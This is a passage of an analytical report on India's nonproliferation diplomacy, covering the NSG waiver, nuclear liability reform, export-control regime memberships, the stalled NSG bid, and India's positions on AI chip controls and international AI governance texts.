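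### The 2011 rule on enrichment and reprocessing

The waiver set separate terms for exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology, the two ways to obtain the explosive material for a bomb. These exports stayed under two paragraphs of the NSG guidelines, under which suppliers were to "exercise restraint" in 2008. Members were already negotiating stricter criteria, and one draft required the buyer to belong to the NPT. American diplomats used the prospect of that rule to persuade the objectors not to write a ban on these exports into the waiver.

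In June 2011, the NSG adopted a rule that buyers of enrichment or reprocessing technology must be NPT members in good standing. India saw this as taking back part of the deal, since Bush had promised "full" civil nuclear cooperation. The waiver's wording supported the NSG, because it had never exempted these exports from the two paragraphs of the NSG guidelines that cover them. But the new rule again sorted buyers by treaty status, and India could not meet it through good conduct.

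India probably lost little in practice, because it already had its own enrichment and reprocessing plants, the United States had ruled out selling it more, and France had left the technology out of its 2008 agreement with India. But the change showed that India's position was weak. It had promised to adhere to guidelines that other governments could rewrite, and it had no vote on amendments, although the NSG chair was to consult it about them.

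### Fuel arrived, but most reactors did not

Uranium suppliers quickly made deals with India. The French company Areva agreed in December 2008 to supply 300 tonnes, and Kazakhstan became a regular supplier. Canada signed a nuclear agreement with India in June 2010. Russia continued building reactors at Kudankulam. American firms expected to build at least two large power stations, but by early 2015 much of the trade with the United States had not begun.

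An Indian law was a large part of the reason. International practice makes a plant's operator pay for an accident and protects the companies that supplied the equipment, because few would sell it otherwise. The Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 capped what the operator would pay but also let the operator recover money from a supplier whose equipment or services were defective, even if the contract did not provide for this. The United States, Russia and France all objected. Nicholas Burns, who had negotiated the deal for Bush, wrote in 2014 that the law had "scuttled" it.

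India tried to reassure suppliers without repealing its 2010 liability law. It published regulations in 2011, but the United States said they did not settle the matter. In 2016 India joined an international convention on compensation for nuclear damage, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act*, though many observers had argued that the 2010 law was inconsistent with the convention.

In December 2025, Parliament replaced the law with the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act. Both houses passed it within four days of its introduction, and the president signed it on 20 December. An operator can now recover money from a supplier only if a written contract provides for it or if someone intended to cause nuclear damage, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The act also ends the government's monopoly on nuclear power generation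 (Sharma 2026, *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*).

The new system was still incomplete in the summer of 2026. Lawyers even disagree about whether the SHANTI Act is in force. Oak and Budhwar (2026), in *SHANTI Act and India's Nuclear Energy Governance Framework*, write that it took effect when the president signed it, while another note on Mondaq treats the old laws as valid until the government brings the Act into force. In July the government told Parliament that it had granted no private licences and would consider applications only once the rules were final (Webindia123, *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted*, 2026).

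Draft rules followed in August (World Nuclear News, *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules*, 2026). They require a foreign reactor design to be approved by the regulator in its country of origin and to be already operating somewhere (The Pioneer, *DAE mandates insurance cover for nuclear operators*, 2026). American companies were preparing comments on licensing and liability, due by 4 September (Mehta, *US Nuclear Industry Readies Detailed Submission On India's SHANTI Rules*, 2026). India therefore took more than fifteen years to remove a barrier it had created itself, and it was still unclear whether suppliers would build reactors.

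### Did the exemption weaken the NPT?

Daryl Kimball, who directed the Arms Control Association, called the deal a "non-proliferation disaster" (Lobe 2008, *Senate Passes Nuke Deal Over Escalation Fears*). He objected partly on principle, because India now had much of the civil access that the NPT promises to members without nuclear weapons, even though its arsenal was growing and it chose which facilities to open to inspection.

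Critics also feared that the deal would help India build bombs, because India could fuel its civil reactors with foreign uranium and save its scarce domestic uranium for weapons. This fear was reasonable, since Singh promised Parliament that no shortage would limit the strategic programme. Pakistan took the fear seriously. Pakistan and China then announced more reactors for Pakistan, and Pakistan blocked talks on a fissile material treaty. Levine could not tell whether the American deal caused these decisions or was an excuse for them. He also cites Mistry's argument that India could have enlarged its stockpile without using more domestic uranium.

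The deal's defenders compared it with the very limited oversight that had existed before. ElBaradei told the IAEA Board that the number of Indian reactors under the agency's safeguards would rise from six to 14 by 2014, according to UN News' *UN nuclear watchdog approves India safeguards agreement* (2008). India kept to that schedule and later put more facilities under safeguards. By December 2019 the IAEA listed 28 safeguarded facilities, including six reactors that had not been under construction when India wrote its separation plan. India had also promised to follow the NSG's export rules, which it had no duty to do in 1974 or 1998.

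The deal's defenders are right that it brought India under more rules. The permanent safeguards on Indian-built reactors were a real concession, since India had opposed reactor safeguards as far back as 1960. Most of India's other promises were to keep doing what it was already doing, and none capped its nuclear arsenal. India had refused full-scope safeguards for three decades, and the deal achieved more than the embargo had, but mostly in the civil nuclear program.

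The damage to the NPT is harder to measure. Levine found that by 2015 only China and Pakistan had cited the deal to justify specific acts against non-proliferation norms, though he thought it had made American requests for restraint less credible. Nomeen Kassi, a researcher at a Pakistani think tank, asks in *India and the Quiet Erosion of Non-Proliferation Order* (The Diplomatic Insight) why other countries outside the treaty could not have an exemption on similar technical terms. Pakistan has an obvious interest in the question, but it is a fair one, because the NSG exempted India by name and set no standard of conduct that another country could meet. India accepted the exemption, though it had long attacked the NPT for fixing in advance which countries it favoured.

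## Why did three export control groups admit India when the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not?

The 2008 waiver let foreign suppliers sell to India, but India still had to follow nuclear export rules that other governments wrote and could change without it. Joining the supplier groups would give it a vote. In November 2010 President Barack Obama pledged American support for India's entry into the NSG, and from the same year his administration backed its entry into the MTCR. By January 2018 India belonged to three of the four groups, but the NSG had discussed its membership at length without reaching a decision.

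The four applications are easy to compare because India changed little between them. Each time it had the same nuclear arsenal and the same export law, and it still refused to join the NPT. All four groups also admit members by consensus, so any one member could have kept India out of its group.

### How India prepared

India published its first list of controlled exports in 1995 and replaced it in 2001 with the one it uses today, according to the Ministry of External Affairs' *Handbook on India's Strategic Trade Control System* (2025). The current list covers "Special Chemicals, Organisms, Materials, Equipment and Technologies" (SCOMET). An Indian company needs government authorisation to export anything on it, and applies to the Department of Atomic Energy, the Department of Defence Production or the Directorate General of Foreign Trade (DGFT), depending on the item.

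In June 2005, six weeks before Bush and Singh announced their nuclear deal, India enacted a law against helping anyone to acquire weapons of mass destruction. The preamble to the Ministry of External Affairs' *Weapons of Mass Destruction and their Delivery Systems Act* (2005) calls India a "Nuclear Weapon State" and commits it not to transfer nuclear weapons or "assist, encourage, or induce" any other country to make them. The quoted words about assistance come from Article I of the NPT, which sets out the duties of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. India had stayed out of the treaty for 37 years and could not join it as a nuclear-weapon state, but its law now declared the main duty of those states.

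India wanted other governments to notice the Act. Eleven days after it became law, India's mission in Vienna described it in a letter that the IAEA circulated to all members as *INFCIRC/647* (2005). The Act took effect in November 2006, and in 2010 Parliament amended the main foreign trade law to match it.

India's next step was to follow the regimes' rules without being a member. It had followed the MTCR's guidelines since 2008 as part of the nuclear deal, according to domain-b's *India gains admission to missile control regime, MTCR*. It also matched its export control list to the NSG's, and the Department of Defence Production says it still does.

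India took longer to adopt the Wassenaar lists. A revision of SCOMET in DGFT's *Notification No. 05* (2017) took effect on 1 May 2017, seven months before India joined the group. It filled Category 6, previously reserved, with a munitions list that followed Wassenaar's, according to an official quoted in DNA's *India export control in line with Wassenaar Arrangement*. IDSA's *Changes in the SCOMET List* points out that the government already controlled military stores under a separate notice, so the change was partly one of form.

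India took on most of the duties of membership before it could vote as a member. This left few further commitments that India could offer, or that members could demand, in exchange for admission.

### Three admissions

India applied to the MTCR in 2015, and Italy blocked the application at that October's meeting in Rotterdam. Davenport (2015), in *India's Bid to Join Missile Regime Fails*, cites an official at the meeting who thought Italy's motive was unrelated to missiles. India had arrested two Italian marines over a fatal shooting at sea in 2012, and the two governments were still arguing about their trial. Nine other countries had also applied and none got in, in some cases because Russia objected to eastern European candidates. The regime had last admitted a member in 2004.

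Italy and India then settled their dispute. India announced on 2 June 2016 that it had subscribed to the Hague Code of Conduct, and no country objected to its MTCR membership by the deadline a few days later, according to King's College London's *This time, no objection to India's MTCR membership* (2016). India became a member on 27 June.

The Wassenaar Arrangement admitted India at its meeting of 6 and 7 December 2017. In its statement of thanks, India singled out Japan and France, which had acted as rapporteurs on its application (Embassy of India, Tokyo, *India Joins the Wassenaar Arrangement*, 2017). According to Indian Defence Review, Russia, the United States, France and Germany had supported the application.

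The Australia Group followed on 19 January 2018. Its members had expressed "very strong support" at their meeting the previous June and reached consensus between meetings (Australia Group, 2018). There is no sign that any government resisted India's entry into either group.

### What India gained and what it kept

India did not give up any weapons programme to join these groups. The MTCR restricts its members' exports but lets them build their own missiles, and India already had several types that could carry nuclear weapons. The Hague Code calls for restraint in developing ballistic missiles, but it is voluntary, and its main practical commitments are to give notice before launches and declare policy each year. India had already agreed in 2005 to notify Pakistan before ballistic missile tests. When India joined the Australia Group, it had no relevant weapons programme to give up, because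 it had finished destroying its mustard agent under the Chemical Weapons Convention nine years earlier.

The gains are harder to identify. When India applied to the MTCR, it said that not being a member had hurt its space programme. After India joined, its Ministry of External Affairs told Parliament that it expected easier access to advanced space technology and more joint production with foreign companies. Membership guarantees neither. It may make foreign officials more willing to approve sales to India, but nobody appears to have measured this.

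An official familiar with India's MTCR bid told Arms Control Today that one of India's "primary motivations" was to strengthen its case for joining the NSG (*India Joins Ballistic Missile Initiatives*, 2016). Indian coverage of the Australia Group's decision to admit India also treated it as a step towards the NSG.

### The application to the NSG

India could already buy reactors and uranium under the waiver, so the NSG bid was mostly about influence and standing. As a member, India could have blocked another change like the 2011 rule on enrichment and reprocessing, and it would have joined the governments that set the rules of nuclear trade. Indian officials emphasized energy instead, arguing that an early decision would help India reach its target of 40% non-fossil generating capacity by 2030.

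India says it applied to join the NSG on 12 May 2016. *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid* (Kimball, 2016) gives the date as 15 May. Pakistan announced its unilateral adherence to the group's guidelines on 18 May and applied the next day, according to IDSA's *India and the NSG Membership*. No country outside the NPT had applied before, and the group's chairman, the Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi, called a special meeting in Vienna for 9 June.

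On 3 June US Secretary of State John Kerry wrote to governments he thought were sceptical and asked them "not to block consensus" on India. China's ambassador in Vienna wrote to Grossi on 7 June to object to any formal discussion of the two bids. The ambassador called NPT membership "one of the prerequisite factors" for considering an applicant.

The group held its annual meeting in Seoul later that month. India could not attend as a non-member, but its foreign secretary, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, went there to lobby delegations. On 23 June, while Prime Minister Narendra Modi was appealing to President Xi Jinping at a summit in Tashkent, China spent five hours in Seoul keeping India's application off the agenda, according to The Wire's *India Stumbles at NSG Door, Blames 'One Country' for Tripping It Up*. The members met for three hours that night to discuss how countries outside the NPT might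 take part. The next day they announced only that they would continue those discussions.

### China and the other doubters

India blamed "one country" for raising procedural hurdles. China's negotiator, Wang Qun, replied that the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a whole had made the rule on NPT membership and that other members shared China's concern.

Wang was partly right. The Wire names Brazil, Ireland, Austria, New Zealand, Turkey and Switzerland as governments that questioned how the group should admit a country from outside the treaty. Business Standard's *India's NSG dream hits the Great Wall of China* adds South Africa and Norway. Switzerland had promised Modi its support earlier the same month. Both outlets report from unnamed sources that 38 of the 48 members backed India. That figure is probably too high, because diplomats told Kimball that some governments that publicly favoured India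 had joined China in asking for more consultation.

The doubters had different objections. New Zealand and Brazil thought special treatment for India would weaken the non-proliferation rules, while Turkey wanted the group to treat India and Pakistan equally, according to DW's *India's unsuccessful NSG bid* (2016). One government raised a technical problem. The NSG's guidelines are written for exports to "any non-nuclear-weapon State", and in 2008 the group had agreed that the waiver did not recognise India as a nuclear-weapon state. If India joined, the members would have to decide whether to class it as a nuclear-weapon or a non-nuclear-weapon state.

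A government that opposes an applicant might well ask for criteria first, because it expects them to include something the applicant will refuse, such as signing the CTBT. An Indian spokesman, Vikas Swarup, was therefore unconvincing when he argued that countries raising questions of process could not really be opposed to India's admission, since opponents would have no reason to raise them. Toby Dalton, a specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, thought that India and the United States had forced a decision before the group had worked through the legal issues.

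India had a better argument about the rule itself. Adherence to the NPT is one of the factors the NSG lists for members to consider when a country applies. According to IDSA's *India, the NSG, and the Chinese Impasse* (2016), the United States had argued in a 2011 paper that members should consider these factors but need not insist on every one. IDSA also points to France, which took part in the NSG in the 1970s without belonging to the NPT, so treaty membership was not always required. The French precedent is of limited help to India, because France had tested a bomb before 1967 and could join the NPT as a nuclear-weapon state at any time, as it did in 1992.

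Pakistan's application strengthened China's position. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, an American research institute, doubted that any member except China, and possibly Turkey, was enthusiastic about it. Pakistan had a poor export record because the network of its nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan had sold weapons technology abroad. But with two applicants from outside the treaty, the members had to consider what rule should apply to such countries, and many that would not have opposed India by name were willing to raise that question.

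India wanted the NSG to judge each applicant on merit. Krepon replied that merit has to be measured against some standard. He thought the NSG should stop requiring NPT membership and look at conduct instead, including whether an applicant had signed the test ban and was still adding to its arsenal. Under his approach, India would not have had to join the NPT, but it would have faced demands it had refused elsewhere.

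### Grossi's nine commitments

After Seoul, the new South Korean chairman asked Grossi, who later became head of the IAEA, to look for a compromise. On 6 December 2016 Grossi circulated a draft list of commitments for applicants outside the NPT. The text is in the Arms Control Association's *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation*.

| The applicant would | India's position in December 2016 |
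|---|---|
| Strictly separate its present and future civil plants from the rest | Had done so under its own plan |
| Declare all civil plants to the IAEA | Had declared those it chose to call civil |
| Put declared plants under safeguards, and future ones that it and the IAEA agree are eligible | Agreement in force, but India alone decides what to list |
| Have an Additional Protocol for civil plants | In force since 2014 |
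| Keep imported items out of unsafeguarded plants | Already a condition of the waiver |
| Commit not to conduct any nuclear test | Voluntary moratorium only |
| Describe its plans and policies in support of the CTBT | Had not signed |
| Work towards eliminating nuclear weapons | Declared policy for decades |
| Join a consensus on other applicants from outside the NPT | A new commitment, meant to stop India from blocking Pakistan |

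The Arms Control Association objected that Grossi's draft required nothing of India beyond what it had promised in 2008. The Wire's *New Draft Proposal on NSG Membership Unlikely to Please India* (2016) predicted that India would reject the draft because of its clauses on testing. The Wire read the text more accurately, because the draft required India to promise never to test. India had always described its moratorium as its own choice, not something given in exchange for the waiver or anything else. In its agreement with Japan a month earlier, India had acknowledged that Japan could stop cooperating after a test, but it had not promised never to test.

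Under the draft, a nuclear test would have led only to consultations, which could have ended in suspended trade or expulsion but did not have to. The draft also did not require new members to sign the CTBT. Every existing member had signed it, and in the consultations after Seoul several governments had suggested making signature a condition of entry, according to the Arms Control Association.

China had little reason to like Grossi's draft either. In November it had demanded a formula that was "non-discriminatory and applicable to all non-NPT states", and "non-discriminatory" was a word India itself favoured. The draft met that demand on paper because it did not name any country, but in practice India already met most of the conditions and Pakistan met few. Even as a member, Pakistan would have needed its own waiver before it could import reactors. South Asian Voices' *NSG Pakistan* complained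 that the proposal weighed heavily in India's favour. India, now one of the countries with the advantage, had made much the same complaint about the test ban in 1996.

### The bid since 2016

Dalton guessed in June 2016 that the NSG might need another year or two, but India's application is still pending ten years later. India's official 2025 handbook lists three memberships, not including the NSG. When Modi visited Slovakia in 2026, the Slovak government reaffirmed what a joint statement called its "constructive approach" to India's membership, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. India evidently still asks its partners for such statements, but there is little public evidence of progress inside the group.

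The delay has not deprived India of much fuel. In July 2026, Australia agreed to sell it uranium after a twelve-year wait (Dutta 2026, *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*). India was still outside both the NPT and the NSG, and it has no vote on the NSG's rules.

### Three explanations

| Group | Outcome for India | Obstacle | China a member? | Treaties behind the group |
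|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCR | Joined June 2016 | Italy, over the marines | No | None |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Joined December 2017 | None reported | No | None |
| Australia Group | Joined January 2018 | None reported | No | Chemical and biological conventions, both of which India had joined |
| NSG | Not admitted | China, with doubts among others | Yes | NPT |

The simplest explanation is that China belongs to the NSG but not to the other three groups. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, China's absence and the settlement with Italy made it easier for India to join those three. Italy's objection concerned a single court case and ended when the case was settled. China's reasons for obstructing India were hard to bargain away, because China is India's rival and Pakistan's partner, and India, once in the NSG, could have permanently blocked Pakistan from joining.

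China was also selective in its stated concern for the NPT. The Arms Control Association, which itself opposed India's entry, says China's nuclear trade with Pakistan is contrary to the NSG's rules. The treaty was therefore probably not China's main reason for opposing India.

But China's seat in the NSG does not explain why other governments had doubts about admitting India. All eight governments that reportedly raised questions in Seoul were also members of the MTCR, which admitted India by consensus, according to Chronicle.lu's *India becomes 35th member of Missile Technology Control Regime*. They let India into the missile regime in early June 2016 and questioned its entry into the NSG later that month, though India's record had not changed. These governments were apparently content to have India as a partner in export control but worried about what its entry would do to the nuclear rules.

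This supports the second explanation, the NSG's tie to the NPT. The group relies on the treaty for its main condition of sale as well as its admission procedure. That condition, full-scope safeguards, depends on the treaty's two classes of states, and India fits neither. Members adopted it in Warsaw in 1992, according to IDSA's *Membership Expansion in the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2016). The Australia Group, by contrast, supports two treaties that India had joined, and the MTCR does not support any treaty.

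But a reference to the NPT does not by itself keep India out. Wassenaar's membership criteria also list adherence to the NPT as a factor to consider. When its members admitted India, they confirmed that the criteria "continue to apply", according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *India becomes 42nd WA Participating State* (2017). They could read the reference loosely because controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods do not depend on which countries are nuclear-weapon states.

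The third explanation is that India was less involved in the disputes that led to the other regimes. The NSG was created in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, so admitting India could look like a reward for the test. This explanation fits Wassenaar and the Australia Group well enough, but not the MTCR. *India's Membership of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Nayan and Kolås 2016) recalls that the United States took action against India and a Russian entity over missile technology in 1992. Although India had been a target of the missile controls, the regime admitted it after one unrelated objection.

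The only group that refused India has both China as a member and a tie to the NPT, so four cases cannot fully separate the effects of the two. The 2008 waiver offers a little more evidence, because both factors were present then too and the group still reached consensus under heavy American pressure. The United States also lobbied in 2016, but The Wire judged that effort far less visible than the one in 2008. China also had less to concede in 2008, because the waiver gave India access to nuclear trade but no vote in the group.

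Most likely, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's tie to the NPT raised doubts well beyond China, and China's opposition has made those doubts enough to keep India out for ten years. Without China, the other governments would probably have given way eventually, as they did in 2008, perhaps in return for a firmer promise on testing, but this is a guess because they never had to decide.

### Chip controls made outside Wassenaar

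Of the three regimes India joined, Wassenaar matters most for AI because its dual-use list covers electronics and computers. India has been an active member. According to Lokmat Times' *India hosts technical briefing for 20 outreach nations in Vienna*, it chaired the plenary in 2023 and held a technical briefing in Vienna that June for members and more than 20 outside countries, the first in five years. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) records that members updated the control lists that year.

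The most important recent controls on chips were made outside Wassenaar. Russia is a member and can block any addition to the lists, and since it invaded Ukraine in 2022 the United States and its partners have increasingly coordinated new controls among themselves. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department added controls on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and metal 3D printing. The full title of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions*, describes these controls as consistent with those of "international partners". The rule lets exporters send the new items without a licence to countries with equivalent controls. Only a small group qualified at first, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Expands Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor Tech to Secure Industry Leadership* (2024).

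A year later India adopted similar controls. On 23 September 2025 it revised SCOMET, with effect from 23 October, and filled the previously empty Category 7 with "Certain Emerging Technologies". ELP's *SCOMET Update 2025* (2025), a note by an Indian law firm, says that the revision brings India into line with the regimes it belongs to and with other jurisdictions, and mentions a similar update by the European Union. The comparison with other jurisdictions is more accurate, since much of Category 7 overlaps with controls that the United States and its partners had introduced outside Wassenaar.

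The new category includes a threshold for AI chips. The Ministry of External Affairs' *SCOMET List* (2025) controls any chip with a "Total Processing Performance" of 6,000 or more, and any computer that contains one. This figure is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 750 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 6,000 and needs an authorisation. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, scores about 5,000 and does not need one. Its successor, the H100, scores more than 15,000.

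India, or another government whose wording it used, seems to have adapted the American chip rules of 2023 and changed one example without changing the other. The Indian list's second example of a chip that reaches 6,000 performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but 300 × 16 is only 4,800, which was the threshold in the American rules.

India's seat in Wassenaar therefore lets it veto what the group adopts, but not controls that suppliers agree on elsewhere. There is no public evidence that India helped design the chip and quantum controls it now enforces. With these controls, much as with the NSG's, India applies at home a list that other governments wrote.

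India's chip threshold is also a light obligation. It applies to exports, and India makes hardly any such chips, so in practice it mostly stops companies from re-exporting imported ones to a third country without permission. It does not limit how many of these chips an Indian developer may use or how large a model the developer may train. India had no matching controls when the American exception began, so it could hardly have qualified then. Adopting such controls removed one obstacle, but the United States decides which countries are on the list.

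## What positions has India taken in AI negotiations?

India wrote its 2025 chip controls into its own law without negotiating them with anyone. When governments have negotiated texts on AI, India has usually signed the nonbinding ones on civilian uses. It has been much more reluctant to sign texts on military AI, even nonbinding ones.

| Date | Text | Legally binding? | India |
|---|---|---|---|
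| **Civilian AI** | | | |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | No | Signed |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | No | Signed |
| February 2025 | Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | No | Signed, as co-chair |
| July 2025 | BRICS leaders' statement on AI governance | No | Joined |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | No | Signed, as host |
| July 2026 | Agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization | Yes | Stayed out |
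| September 2026 | BRICS New Delhi Declaration | No | Joined, as host |
| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | No | Not among the first signatories |
| **Military AI** | | | |
| February 2023 and September 2024 | Texts of the military AI summits in The Hague and Seoul | No | Endorsed neither |
| December 2023 | General Assembly resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons | No | Voted against |
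| December 2024 | General Assembly resolution 79/62 on autonomous weapons | No | Abstained |
| Late 2025 | General Assembly resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command | No | Abstained |

India also took no part in drafting the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first legally binding treaty on the subject. Every AI agreement India has signed is non-binding, so its signatures are weak evidence of what it would do with a treaty. Its refusals are more informative, because most of the texts it turned down were also non-binding.

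### From Bletchley to Paris

At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, India joined the United States, China, 25 other countries and the European Union in agreeing that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also agreed that developers of frontier models have a particularly strong responsibility for making them safe. In Seoul the following May, ministers from India and 26 other countries agreed to help identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without mitigation.

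At the Bletchley and Seoul summits, India accepted in principle that duties should depend on how capable a model is. There is no sign that it called either summit's text discriminatory. But the duties would have fallen on the leading developers, nearly all of them American or Chinese, and required almost nothing of Indian companies. Analysts consulted for CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) observed that India is not yet pushing the AI frontier and has more immediate worries about adopting the technology and managing the consequences.

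Modi co-chaired the third AI summit, in Paris in February 2025, with President Emmanuel Macron. India and China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. At the summit, Modi called for collective efforts to set standards that would "uphold our shared values, address risks, and build trust". An Indian diplomat repeated those words in Geneva two months later, according to the Permanent Mission of India's *Statement by India at the 3rd UNAOC Dialogue* (2025). India was therefore asking for some international governance of AI, but it did not propose any specific obligations.

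### The New Delhi declaration

India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. It was the first of these summits in the Global South, as DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) notes. As host, India had more influence over the summit's text than over any of the earlier ones.

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) has seven themes, which India called "chakras". Under each, the signatories recognised or took note of something that governments and institutions can choose to use.

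| Theme | What the signatories recognised or noted |
|---|---|
| Access to AI resources | A charter on spreading basic AI resources and supporting local innovation |
| Growth and social good | A "commons" for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another |
| Secure and trusted AI | A shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, with a guidance note |
| Science | A network of research institutions that pool their AI capabilities |
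| Social empowerment | A platform for exchanging lessons on adoption |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a playbook on the workforce |
| Resilience and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure |

The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in a text of about two pages. The signatories set no deadlines or thresholds and did not require any state or developer to test models, report incidents or admit inspectors. The text does not mention military uses or contain the words "risk" or "safety". In the section on trust, the signatories refer to "potential security aspects" and recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

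The declaration gained signatories after it was published. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations on the day of publication. The copy on an Indian embassy's website lists 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* gives a total of 91. By any of these counts, about three times as many governments signed as at Bletchley. The United States, which had refused to sign in Paris, was among them.

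Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments" and reported that some participants had hoped for a way to keep the benefits of AI from concentrating in a few American and Chinese companies. India got broad support for wider access to AI, but no company or government promised to provide it.

It is unclear how much of the declaration's weakness India wanted. A host that needs both Washington and Beijing to sign will probably end up with a weak text whatever it prefers. However, India's domestic policy suggests that it may have preferred a weak text anyway. Its representative told the United Nations in July that India's AI guidelines aim at growth for everyone "without stifling innovation". There is no public evidence that India tried to get firmer duties into the declaration and failed.

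### Capacity first, and at the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member state. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, led the Indian delegation.

Singh told the meeting that before the Global South could take a meaningful part in AI governance, "we must first close the glaring capacity gaps that exist today", according to The Tribune's *AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights, prevent misuse*. He argued that many countries cannot yet build or assess AI systems, and that rules made before they can will be written by others. India's nuclear diplomats seldom made this kind of argument; they complained that the NPT's rules were unfair to a country that could already build a bomb.

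The word "first" could be read in two ways. India might want richer countries to pay for training, computing power and expertise while the negotiations go on. Or it might want developing countries to have no obligations until the gap has closed, a development-based tier like the one it obtained under the Montreal Protocol. The speech fits the milder reading better, because Singh did not ask for an exemption.

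IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reports that Singh also said the discussion must take place at the United Nations. He called the Dialogue "a deciding forum" and asked governments to "choose consensus over conflict". But the Dialogue is meant for exchanging views and complementing work done elsewhere, and it cannot bind anyone, so India risks little by praising it. Still, the preference for the UN fits India's earlier conduct. India has usually wanted arms control talks held where every state concerned has a seat and no group of suppliers decides alone.

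### Why India stayed out of the Shanghai organisation

Nine days after Singh's speech, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which President Xi Jinping had proposed a year earlier. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". India is not among the founders, which include Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Pakistan.

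The Indian government appears to have given no public reason, so outside explanations are inferences. *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article in The Week by a fellow of the Centre for Public Policy Research in Kochi, suggests that India had security concerns and was uncomfortable with an organisation that seems to offer an alternative to Western frameworks for AI. Joining could have complicated India's relations with Western partners. The article also describes staying out as risky, because India now has less influence over the rules.

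India's official statements suggest another explanation, its preference for the United Nations. That preference does not fully explain it, because the founders promised to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. India has also joined smaller groups outside the UN, such as Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains.

The wording of the agreement was probably not the obstacle either. The founders committed to "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit", a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy. India had accepted almost the same words in a declaration by BRICS (2025), the group of large emerging economies that includes both India and China. It accepted them again in September 2026, in a declaration adopted in New Delhi.

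The most likely reason is that China leads the organisation. At the launch, Xi spoke of aligning countries' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. India would have helped its main rival become a centre for such rules, in a body that Pakistan had joined from the start. This explanation also fits China's ten-year obstruction of India in the NSG, but it rests on circumstantial evidence, and no Indian official has confirmed it.

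### BRICS

India's absence from WAICO was awkward because it was chairing BRICS at the time. According to The Week, China, Russia, Brazil and South Africa had all joined the new organisation, leaving India the only one of the five older BRICS members outside it. Ethiopia and Indonesia, two newer BRICS members, had also joined.

BRICS leaders issued a separate statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. New India Samachar (2025), an Indian government magazine, summarised it as a call for a collective global effort, with AI developed and used in line with each country's rules and the UN Charter. In Rio, Modi asked for global standards for verifying whether digital content is authentic.

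At the New Delhi summit in September 2026, BRICS leaders said that AI offers "immense opportunities to stimulate economic growth and sustainable development for all", according to Guangming Online's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026). The opening paragraphs of the declaration, published in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), are about global governance in general. They affirm sovereign equality and the central role of the United Nations, and ask for developing countries to have more say in international decisions. These are familiar Indian positions, but all the members share them, so the declaration shows little about what India would want from an AI agreement in particular.

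In June 2026 Modi asked for global cooperation against deepfakes, misinformation and cyber fraud (Indian Prime Minister's Office, 2026). These harms already affect Indians, whichever country trained the model. A rule against them would create work for the companies that supply AI tools, and India, as a large market, would benefit.

### The September 2026 call for control

The leaders of Finland and Norway launched a firmer proposal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September 2026. They ask companies for mandatory testing before they deploy a model, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states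 when capability thresholds are crossed".

Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission were the first to sign the European call. India was not among them, but neither were the United States, China, Britain or France, and the call stayed open for more endorsements. India's absence is therefore not a refusal, though it does show that India was in no hurry to support verification and capability thresholds. India was also not among the first members of WAICO, the Chinese initiative. Countries could support both initiatives, as South Africa and Kazakhstan did by signing the call and joining WAICO.

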